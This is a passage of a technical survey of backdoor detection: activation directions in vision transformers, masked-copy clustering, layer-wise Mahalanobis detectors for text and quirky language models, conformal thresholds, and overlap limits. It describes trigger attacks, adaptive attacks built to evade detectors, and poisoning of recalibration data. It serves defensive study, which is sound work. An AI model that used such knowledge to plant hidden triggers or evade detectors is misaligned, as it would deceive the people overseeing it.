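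Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, traced this movement in public backdoored models with 12 blocks. They assumed that they knew the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't. For each layer they took pairs of images, $x$ without the trigger and $x'$ with it, and averaged the difference in activations:

$$r_l = \operatorname{avg}\big[\phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x)\big]$$

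If this backdoor direction carries the trigger's effect, adding it to a clean image should activate the backdoor, and subtracting it from a trojaned image should deactivate the backdoor. The 33 tested models assigned an average of 97.7% of trojaned images to the target class.

Adding the direction to all tokens at one layer made the model assign 93.7% of clean images to the target class, compared with 67.6% when it was added to the class token alone. Subtracting it from all tokens restored the correct class for 53.8% of trojaned images, compared with 21.3% for the class token alone.

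They then removed the direction from the weights. If $r$ has length 1, replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $W - rr^{\top}W$ ensures that what it writes to the tokens has no component along $r$. On average, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was an attack on CIFAR-100 that blended a pattern over the whole image.

The layer at which the direction became effective in the class token depended on the trigger, and was around the fifth or sixth for ISSBA. Triggers that slightly change the whole image, such as ISSBA, WaNet and an attack that reduces the number of colours, reached the class token earlier than fixed patterns did. In a smaller transformer with a BadNets patch, changing the class token worked only in the last few layers, although changing all tokens worked from the start. A detector that reads only the class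 token in a middle layer could therefore miss a patch that is already visible in other tokens.

This is weaker support for density detectors than it seems. Karayalçin and colleagues compared each trojaned image with its own clean version, which usually belongs to another class, whereas a density score compares it with clean images of the target class. In late layers, the backdoor direction may mostly represent evidence for the target class, which genuine target-class images also contain. A direction that controls the backdoor therefore does not necessarily separate trojaned images from clean images of the target class.

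### Clustering masked copies of one image

Many applications use only the part of a network that turns an image into a vector, called an embedding. Such an encoder has no classes of its own, and the user often has none of the data that its maker trained it on. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, replace both the predicted class and the reference set with altered copies of the input itself. (They are not the team that searched image-and-text training data for poison.)

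The method is based on the expectation that the trigger dominates the embedding of a trojaned image. Hiding a few patches should then change the embedding little until enough of the trigger is hidden, when it should jump to that of a clean image. The embedding of an image that was clean to begin with should change more gradually.

1. Divide the image into 16 by 16 patches and mask them one after another in random order, keeping the first three quarters of the resulting sequence.
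2. Compute the embedding of every masked copy.
3. Average the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the first five embeddings, and multiply the average by a factor $s$ to get a radius.
4. Cluster all the embeddings with DBSCAN, which joins points that have enough neighbours within the radius. Flag the image if more than one cluster results.

The radius adapts to the image. With $s = 50$, a trojaned image whose first five embeddings are 0.001 apart on average gets a radius of 0.05, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. A clean image whose first five are 0.01 apart gets a radius of 0.5, so the same jump stays within one cluster. The radius has the same role as the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate.

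Huang and colleagues compared their method with two others. PatchProcessing removes and shuffles patches and counts how often the predicted label changes. DeDe trains a second network to reconstruct images from embeddings and flags those with large errors. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Attack and encoder | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
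| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.3%, 22.7% | 89.0%, 18.5% | 95.8%, 17.4% |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 74.7%, 25.1% | 69.9%, 20.9% | 82.8%, 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 63.1%, 31.8% | 70.2%, 25.3% | 93.1%, 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 83.0%, 26.8% | 55.1%, 28.0% | 95.8%, 25.8% |
| BadVision, encoder of LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0%, 27.5% | 7.0%, 29.7% | 97.0%, 23.8% |

LLaVA-1.5 is a model that describes images and answers questions about them. BadVision spreads its trigger over the whole image, so BackdoorIDS isn't limited to detecting small patches. About half of the Drupe images that BackdoorIDS missed were harmless because they didn't activate the backdoor.

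The main difficulty is the false positive rates. Only 5% of the test images were trojaned, so even in the BadVision test fewer than one in five flagged images had a trigger. On the traffic signs used with Drupe, counting rejected clean images as errors lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 56.0%. The final rule may be part of the problem. DBSCAN gives isolated points a separate label, and if the implementation counts this label as a second cluster, a few stray embeddings are enough to get a clean image flagged. A larger $s$ reduces false positives but also catches fewer trojaned images.

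Processing all the copies took 0.03 seconds per image with ResNet-18 and 3.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5, in addition to the 9.9 seconds LLaVA-1.5 took to answer.

### Text classifiers, layer by layer

A trigger in text may be a rare word, a fixed sentence or a style of writing. BERT, a 12-layer transformer that researchers often use to classify text, also has a class token. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, measured how well that token separates clean and trojaned sentences in every layer. (Activation clustering comes from a different Chen.) They used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes, on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUCs were:

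| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.545 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.752 |
| Rare word, built to survive retraining (RIPPLES) | 0.506 | 0.522 | 0.983 | 0.848 | 0.518 |
| Poison planted at every layer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.862 |
| Changed word embedding | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.786 |
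| Changed word embedding, no task data | 0.542 | 0.709 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.785 |

Layer 7 worked well for all six attacks, but the last layer was the worst of these five layers for two attacks and close to chance for RIPPLES. This pattern fits a network that first recognises the trigger and then represents the sentence like any other positive review. A defender can't simply adopt layer 7, because the best layer may be different for another model or attack.

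Chen and colleagues' detector, DAN, therefore reads every layer. Distances in different layers have different scales, so it subtracts the clean mean from each layer's distance $M_l(x)$ and divides by the clean standard deviation:

$$S(x) = \max_l \frac{M_l(x) - \operatorname{mean}(M_l)}{\operatorname{sd}(M_l)}$$

An input is suspicious if it looks abnormal in any layer. DAN estimates the class means and covariance from 80% of the clean samples and the normal range of distances from the other 20%, because distances measured on the first group are misleadingly small.

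With a threshold set for 5% false positives on validation data, DAN missed an average of 0.5% of trojaned sentences on one set of film reviews and 3.1% on another. The false positive rates on test data were 6.0% and 5.2%. It did worse on tweets, missing 30.1% of trojaned inputs in one of the attacks on a word's embedding.

A large distance can also hide which neurons are abnormal. The defence in *BadActs* (2024) models the normal activations of individual neurons. In one test, attackers trained their models to keep trojaned activations close to clean ones. This shrank the overall distances substantially, but certain neurons stayed far outside their clean range, so the defence became only moderately less effective.

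### Fewer layers and the changes between them

Reading every layer adds noise from layers that show no sign of the trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data, as measured by the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them. At each of these layers, it measures each input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all clean samples, whatever their class.

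Such a distance doesn't need a predicted class, but because it uses a single mean, an input in the empty gap between two classes looks normal. Choosing the layers with the widest gaps makes this problem worse.

The second part of the score describes how the activations change from one layer to the next. Hu and colleagues subtract each layer's vector from the following one, stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. This part is $s_1/\sum_j s_j$. Singular values of 6, 2 and 2 give 0.6, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A high value means most of the changes follow one direction, which Hu and colleagues regard as a sign of a trigger. They then put the two parts on a common scale and take a weighted average to get the final score.

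They tested text classification on BERT, BART and two larger models, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. These are some of the AUCs on film reviews:

| Trigger and model | DAN | BadActs score | DUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, BERT | 0.910 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Rare word, LLaMA | 0.622 | 0.876 | 0.944 |
| Fixed sentence, BERT | 0.580 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Fixed sentence, LLaMA | 0.593 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
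| Biblical style, BERT | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.881 |
| Biblical style, LLaMA | 0.778 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| Sentence structure, BERT | 0.772 | 0.728 | 0.903 |
| Sentence structure, LLaMA | 0.707 | 0.915 | 0.929 |

Averaged over all models, attacks and three datasets, DUP had an AUC of 0.981, compared with 0.946 for the BadActs score and 0.841 for DAN. It missed 6.3% of trojaned inputs at a false positive rate of 5.9%.

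Hu and colleagues' figures for DAN are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Chen and colleagues reported that DAN missed 0.27% of the sentences with a fixed-sentence trigger, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it missed 95.6% with the same version of BERT and the same reviews. Hu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, but that alone hardly explains such a difference, so DUP's lead over DAN may partly reflect how they ran DAN.

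The comparison of layers within DUP is more informative. Across four attacks on BERT, BART and LLaMA, the average AUC was 0.74 with the first half of the layers, 0.94 with the second half, 0.89 with all of them and 0.97 with the three selected layers. The changes between layers contributed little except for the rare-word trigger on BART, where they raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.993. They changed it by less than 0.013 in the other eleven cases, and lowered it in two of them.

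### When there is no predicted class

DUP uses LLaMA and Qwen as classifiers. When a language model generates text instead, it selects each word or part of a word from tens of thousands of candidates, and many different answers to a prompt may be acceptable. Few reference samples would share the same output, so a detector can no longer use the predicted class to decide which samples to compare an input with.

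For a language model, the reference set can be trusted prompts for the same task. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob, so the name works much like a trigger. The reference set consists of easy questions with Alice's name, and the detector must tell hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's. The detector attaches a small classifier to every layer, collects the classifiers' outputs into one vector and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set.

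With only two names, a detector can succeed by noticing that "Alice" is missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for each character. The trusted prompts came from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test prompts came from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each character. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task and read activations from many layers. These are the average AUCs:

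| Score on activations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy, with unlabelled test prompts | 0.936 | 0.791 |

On Llama, the mean AUC over all detectors was at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic tasks but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. The results on three of those five are weak evidence about detection, because Llama had not properly learned to treat the two characters differently. But both models had learned the faulty rule on the sentiment task, and the mean AUC was still 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama.

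A detector can also have a high AUC without recognising wrong answers. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUC was 0.828 for questions on which the characters agreed and 0.790 for those on which they disagreed. The detector responded to the setting of the prompt, whether or not the setting changed the answer.

Density did no better in a test with a normalising flow, a network that turns complicated activations into a simple distribution with a known density. *MAD research update 2*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that the density alone averaged an AUC of 0.581 on Llama, compared with 0.737 for a Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations. This was not a fair test of density estimation, because the flow was trained on the original Llama's activations on general text, not the fine-tuned model's activations on trusted prompts. Neither study tried a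 kernel density estimate.

### A clear difference lost in 4,096 dimensions

The choice of score mattered less than how far apart the two kinds of prompt were. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between their mean activation vectors, divided by the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the means for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all neurons. Detectors generally failed when $S$ was below 0.01 and usually worked when it was above 0.1.

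A simple calculation gives almost the same range. Both models have 4,096 numbers per token in each layer. Suppose these vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so that the total variance is about 4,096. If $S$ is 0.01, the means are $\sqrt{41}$, or 6.4, standard deviations apart, and a detector that measured only along the direction between them would rarely make a mistake. The Mahalanobis distance is computed without that direction and sums over all 4,096. The squared distance of a normal prompt then averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, and the average for an anomalous prompt is only 41 higher, which gives an AUC of about 0.62. If $S$ is 0.1, the difference is 410 and the AUC is above 0.99.

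Unlabelled test prompts can help reveal the direction that separates backdoored activations from normal ones. Quantum entropy, a method adapted from SPECTRE, uses them for this by whitening the test activations with the trusted covariance. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* likewise reports better results from scoring whole batches than single prompts. A screener can't use batches if it must classify the first suspicious prompt on its own.

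The outputs are a poor guide to which models are affected. Across models, tasks and layers, how well the two characters separated in the logits explained only 9% of the variation in how well they separated in the hidden layers. EleutherAI also tried features that estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer, but these did not consistently beat plain activations. The group called its Llama results discouraging, because the model was still clearly using the faulty rule on tasks where the detectors failed, and gave the work a lower priority. All of these tests used short answers such as yes or no, so they don't show how well the scores would work on longer generated text.

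## Setting the threshold so that false alarms stay bounded

A density score or a Mahalanobis distance only ranks inputs, so the defender needs a threshold to decide which ones to reject. A common way to choose it is to assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution. The detector in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) fits such a distribution to the scores of clean samples and flags inputs in its most extreme 0.5%. The real false positive rate may differ from 0.5% because the clean set is usually small. On GTSRB, Jebreel and colleagues' threshold flagged about ten times as many clean images as a normal distribution would predict.

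*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this assumption. It uses conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from ranks, to turn any score into a detector with a bounded false positive rate.

### Ranking an input among held-out clean samples

The standard conformal procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the clean samples into a reference set and $n$ calibration samples.
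2. Build the score from the reference set alone, then score every calibration sample.
3. Score the new input, count the $k$ calibration samples that look at least as suspicious, and compute

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

4. Flag the input if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest false positive rate the defender will accept.

With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags an input if at most four calibration samples look at least as suspicious as it does, because $(1+4)/100 = 0.05$. A clean input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five.

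The argument requires the clean test input and the calibration samples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any score, including a kernel density estimate. But it covers only clean inputs, so it doesn't ensure that the detector catches trojaned ones. Random scores, for example, would also give a false positive rate of 5% but would catch only 5% of trojaned inputs.

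The guarantee also holds for a model with no backdoor, where every alarm is false. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) criticises almost all defences for reporting results only on backdoored models, which leaves their false positive rates on clean models unknown.

The calibration samples must stay out of the reference set because samples in that set score too high. In the earlier four-point example with a bandwidth of 0.1, every reference point would score about 0.25 because the average includes the point itself, while a new input in the middle of the class would score almost zero. A threshold based on the reference points' scores would therefore reject that new input.

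When there are more activations per sample than samples, every sample used to estimate the covariance has the same Mahalanobis distance, so these distances are no help in choosing a threshold. With 100 samples, the distance is always 9.9, whatever their activations are. Kou and colleagues had this problem because they recorded 2,048 activations per sample and had fewer samples than that.

### What the average hides

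The 5% is an average over the calibration sets a defender might draw. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how far one defender's actual rate can be from that average. If scores are continuous, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For $n = 99$ calibration samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, these are 5 and 95, so about 44% of defenders would have a false positive rate above 5%, and one in twenty would have a rate above 9%. With 999 samples, nine in ten would have a rate between about 3.9% and 6.2%.

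The false-alarm rate is also an average over all kinds of clean input. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the detector flags 32% of the clean images in one class and 2% in each of the others. The overall rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but the detector raises too many false alarms in one class to be of much use there. *RPP* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to find poisoned samples in datasets with classes of unequal size, where this problem matters most. If a class makes up 1% of the clean data, flagging all of it adds only one percentage point to the overall rate.

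Calibrating each predicted class separately solves this but needs much more data. With 20 calibration samples in a class, even an input more suspicious than all of them gets $p = 1/21$, or about 4.8%, so a detector with $\alpha = 0.01$ would never flag anything. To flag inputs at that level, the detector needs at least 99 calibration samples per class, or 4,257 for the 43 traffic signs in GTSRB. Fu and colleagues had 4,996 clean images, so only about 17 per class would remain for the reference set.

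### A stricter threshold

Xian and colleagues' own threshold bounds the false positive rate for the defender's actual calibration set, with probability $1-\delta$, instead of on average. To do this, they add a safety margin and place the threshold where the share of calibration scores below it is

$$1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With the 1,000 clean validation samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A defender who asks for at most 5% false positives gets a threshold that only about 7 of the 1,000 samples exceed, so the real rate is probably below 1%. As a result, the detector catches fewer trojaned inputs.

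The theorem doesn't apply if $\alpha$ is smaller than the margin, and getting the margin down to 1% would take about 18,400 samples. When $\alpha$ is too small, Xian and colleagues use the highest calibration score as the threshold, which is safer than their theorem implies. The false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $n$ calibration scores fall in the most suspicious fraction $\alpha$ of the clean distribution, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is about 1 in 23,000.

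In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the average false positive rate over ten runs matched the bound for all ten attacks. But their plots cover rates from 0 to 100%, so a difference of one percentage point is hardly visible, even though it would matter greatly at $\alpha = 0.01$.

### Shrinking the covariance

Xian and colleagues derived their score from an idealised case. Clean data $z$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$, the classifier is linear, and the trigger adds a fixed vector $\gamma$ of known length. The most effective trigger then points in the same direction as the classifier's weights, so a defender who has the classifier can calculate it. The best possible score at any false positive rate increases with

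$$z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z - (z-\gamma)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\gamma)$$

which compares the input's distance from the centre of the clean data with its distance from the centre of the trojaned data.

With a real network the defender doesn't know $\gamma$, so Xian and colleagues keep only the first term and lose the optimality they proved. The full expression simplifies to $2\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ minus a constant, which measures the input along one direction. The first term alone adds up deviations in every direction, most of which are noise.

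They also have to estimate the covariance. The sample covariance $S$ has no inverse when there are more neurons than samples. This is the case for their VGG-19 networks, which have 4,096 neurons in the layer they read, compared with 1,000 validation samples. ResNet-18 has 512, so the inverse exists but is unstable. In some directions the samples vary little by chance, and dividing by these tiny variances gives small deviations enormous weight. The remedy is to blend $S$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

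$$M_\beta = (1-\beta)\,S + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I, \qquad s(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top} M_\beta^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu)$$

Here $d$ is the number of neurons, $\operatorname{Tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the validation samples, whatever their class.

Suppose the estimated variances along two directions are 9.99 and 0.01. A deviation of 1 along the second direction adds 100 to the unshrunken score. With $\beta = 0.5$, the variances become 7.5 and 2.5, and the same deviation adds 0.4. Shrinkage also makes an estimated variance of zero positive, so the inverse always exists. But a trigger whose effect lies in a direction where clean data really do vary little also loses most of its weight. At $\beta = 1$, the score ranks inputs by Euclidean distance.

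Shrinkage has a second purpose here because Xian and colleagues compute $\mu$ and $S$ from the same samples they use for calibration. With 1,000 normally distributed samples, 512 neurons and no shrinkage, the squared distance would average about 512 for those samples and 1,053 for new clean ones, so nearly every clean input would trigger an alarm. To choose $\beta$, they split the validation data, computed the mean and covariance from the larger part, and adjusted $\beta$ to bring the two parts' scores closer together until a statistical test could no longer distinguish them. This gave 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 0.7 for text. The test could have missed a remaining difference, and using separate samples for calibration would have removed the problem.

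### Results on images and text

The evaluation covered 14 attacks and used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and two sets of film reviews. The table compares the kernel density method's AUCs on ResNet-18 with those of STRIP and a defence that uses Euclidean distance between activations.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, STRIP | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, shrunken Mahalanobis | GTSRB, STRIP | GTSRB, Euclidean | GTSRB, shrunken Mahalanobis |
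|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blended pattern | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Correct labels (SIG) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Input-aware | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ISSBA | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Source-specific | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
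| Adaptive blend | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Accounting for the covariance makes a large difference. ISSBA images on GTSRB usually looked more normal than clean ones under Euclidean distance, but the shrunken Mahalanobis distance separated the two almost perfectly.

Qi and colleagues designed the adaptive attacks in the last two rows to suppress the separation of clean and poisoned samples. The GTSRB figures for these rows look swapped. Xian and colleagues report AUCs of 0.998 and 0.992 for the patch with $\beta$ at 0.4 and 0.6, and only 0.91 and 0.862 for the blend at the same settings, but the table, with $\beta$ at 0.5, shows the higher figure for the blend.

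In the same tests, increasing the shrinkage $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.6 on GTSRB lowered the AUC from 0.771 to 0.666 for the source-specific attack and from 0.828 to 0.709 for SIG. The detector also performs worst on these two attacks. They probably move activations in directions where clean images vary little, and heavy shrinkage gives those directions less weight. The single mean, like DUP's, doesn't capture the gaps between classes, which may further hurt detection on a dataset with 43 of them.

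On one set of reviews, the detector beat STRIP against both text attacks but did worse than the two simpler activation-based defences on one of those attacks. Xian and colleagues also tried two attacks that train the network to reduce the distance between clean and trojaned activations. The detector's AUCs against these attacks on GTSRB were 0.86 and 0.82.

AUC is a poor guide to performance under a strict limit on false alarms. In Kou and colleagues' tests on phone screens, a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage had an AUC of 0.989 for the trigger that appears at a random position. With a conformal threshold set for 1% false positives, it detected only 51.5% of the triggered steps.

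Their own detector caught 96.2%. It first selects steps whose distance exceeds a loose threshold, which about 5% of clean steps do. It then checks the selected steps more closely by changing the instruction and blurring parts of the screen to see how much the activations move. The final threshold comes from a separate set of clean steps, so the guarantee covers the whole procedure. Average false positive rates were between 0.6% and 0.8%, although the worst of 20 random splits had 7 false alarms in 298 steps, or 2.3%. Every false alarm was a clean step unusual enough to reach the second check, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those.

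### Why most alarms are false

Even when the false positive rate is bounded, most alarms can be false if trojaned inputs are rare. If one input in 10,000 is trojaned, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 500 false ones per 10,000 inputs, so about 0.19% of its alarms are real. The next table keeps the true positive rate at 95%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lowers it.

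| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real | Calibration samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.19% | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.94% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.7% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 48.7% | 9,999 |

The last column is the smallest $n$ for which $1/(n+1)$ falls to the chosen false-alarm rate. A defender who wants about half of the alarms to be real therefore needs about 10,000 clean calibration samples, or ten times as many if trojaned inputs are ten times rarer.

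For a defender who can wait and judge many inputs together, Bates and colleagues directly control the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th value is at most $j\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $j$ smallest p-values. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged inputs are clean. The proof needed some care because the p-values all come from the same calibration set and so rise and fall together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty.

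The procedure helps only when many inputs are trojaned. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are trojaned and each looks more suspicious than all 999 calibration samples, so each has $p = 0.001$. About 10 clean inputs will have the same value by chance. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit for the 110th smallest $p$ is $110 \times 0.1/10{,}000 = 0.0011$, so the procedure flags all 110 inputs, and about 9% of these alarms are false. If only one input is trojaned, flagging it alone requires a $p$ of about 0.00001, and therefore 99,999 calibration samples.

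### Bounding missed poison instead

In cleaning a training set, discarding some good data does little harm, but missing poisoned data is more serious. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse the test in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*. Their data are image-caption pairs, and an attacker has replaced the captions in 0.5% of them with ones that name the target class.

The method first collects the image-caption pairs that match worst and presumes them poisoned. It then measures the distance from each undecided pair's caption to the captions in this set and uses the distances to compute a conformal p-value, $p$. A pair counts as clean only if $p \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned pairs the defender is willing to miss. Across the attacks tested, the threshold that caught every poisoned pair also flagged an average of 5.79% of clean pairs. This result relies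 on hindsight, because a defender can't know in advance which threshold will catch them all.

The bound requires the undecided poisoned pairs to be exchangeable with the pairs presumed poisoned. This is doubtful, because the presumed pairs are the most extreme in the dataset and may include clean pairs with bad captions. Comparing captions with each other reduces the first problem, because a caption that fits its image badly may still be typical of the attacker's captions.

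### When clean data change

Exchangeability no longer holds when the clean inputs come from a different distribution than the calibration samples. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and a new camera raises all of them by one standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false positives now flags 26% of clean inputs, one set for 1% flags 9%, and one set for 0.1% flags 1.8%. The strictest threshold has the largest relative increase, 18-fold. A change that lowers the scores would reduce false alarms, but might also make the detector miss trojaned inputs.

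The mix of inputs can also change while each kind of input stays the same. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models that compares the suspect model's output with a second model's draft and flags answers where the two often disagree. Most of its false alarms came from clean queries with short answers. If users began to send more of these queries, the false positive rate would rise.

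Kou and colleagues tested six harmless changes to the input on two backdoored models, and the false positive rate stayed between 0.5% and 0.9%. This was not a hard test, because the changes did not make clean steps exceed the distance threshold more often.

Detectors that judge whole models face the same difficulty, with training methods in place of cameras. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score among clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded it by 5% and 6%. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, leaving none among the six clean models. In *CBD* (2023), the defender sets the threshold using a few clean models trained on a small validation set. Their scores can vary more than those of real models, which can push the threshold too high, so the method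 ignores a few of the largest scores.

A defender can watch for drift by tracking the share of inputs flagged. Trojaned inputs are normally rare, so this share is close to the false positive rate. A jump from 5% to 12% means that either the clean data have changed or someone is attacking on a large scale, and people have to inspect some of the flagged inputs to find out which.

If the data have changed, the defender needs new calibration samples and will most obviously take them from recent inputs. An attacker can exploit this by sending trojaned inputs before the recalibration. Suppose 10 of 99 new calibration samples are trojaned and score higher than all the clean ones. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags a later trojaned input only if at most four of those ten score at least as high, which happens 5 times in 11. The detector then misses more than half of the trojaned inputs, and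 it raises almost no false alarms that might prompt the defender to check it again.

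## Why activation-based detectors fail

A conformal threshold limits how many clean inputs a detector flags, but it does not affect how well the score separates trojaned inputs from clean ones. Separation can be poor because the activations of the two groups overlap or because the score ignores a difference between them. A different score at the same layer can help only in the second case, but a low AUC does not distinguish the two cases.

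### What overlap rules out

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of $\phi(x)$ over clean inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and $P_1$ the distribution over trojaned inputs. A detector that reads only $\phi(x)$ amounts to a region $A$ of activation space, because it flags an input if $\phi(x)$ falls inside $A$. Its true positive rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false positive rate is $P_0(A)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference that any region can produce, so

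$$P_1(A) - P_0(A) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.4, a detector with 5% false positives can catch at most 45% of trojaned inputs, whatever score it uses.

Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 show how quickly detection deteriorates as their means move closer together. These are the best rates that any detector can reach:

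| Gap between means | Total variation distance | AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 13% | 3% |

With a gap of 1, the bound allows 43% detection at a 5% false positive rate, but the true maximum is 26%. The bound is exact at only one threshold, halfway between the means, where the detector catches 69% of trojaned inputs and flags 31% of clean ones.

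The gap is measured in standard deviations, so tripling the spread of both groups moves a detector from the first row to the second even if their centres don't move. The theoretical guarantees in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) therefore assume that clean and poisoned samples each concentrate around a centre, and that the centres are at least a minimum distance apart. The paper justifies these assumptions by arguing that training should give backdoored samples recognisable patterns. This is the separation hypothesis again, so the guarantees do not cover attacks for which it fails.

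In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), poisoned and clean samples lay far apart when the backdoor was strong, meaning a large trigger and many poisoned samples. They lay close together when it was weak, for example because the attacker had added correctly labelled cover images. Trigger size does not reliably predict detection, though, since the watermark that kernel density largely missed on faces was larger than the square it caught.

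The total variation distance can't increase from one layer to the next, because every region of a later layer corresponds to a region of the earlier one. Further summaries of $\phi(x)$, such as the three norms that let the colour filter through, can only reduce it. For a visible trigger, the distance in the pixels is close to 1, since ordinary photographs of traffic signs rarely have a white square in the corner. So overlap isn't the reason if a detector fails on the first layers.

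Researchers who have the trigger can test whether overlap between clean and trojaned activations explains a detector's failure at a later layer by training a classifier on labelled examples of both and testing it on new ones. If the classifier detects 90% of the trojaned activations with 5% false positives, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at least about 0.85, and a density score that fails on the same activations is not capturing a difference that the classifier detects. If the classifier also fails, that is weaker evidence that overlap is the cause, because a better classifier might succeed.

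Overlap is a greater obstacle to screening one input than to judging a whole dataset. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* gives a lower bound on the error rate of a detector that knows both distributions and must decide whether $N$ training samples are all clean or come from a mixture with a poisoned share $\gamma$. If both cases are equally likely, the error rate is at least

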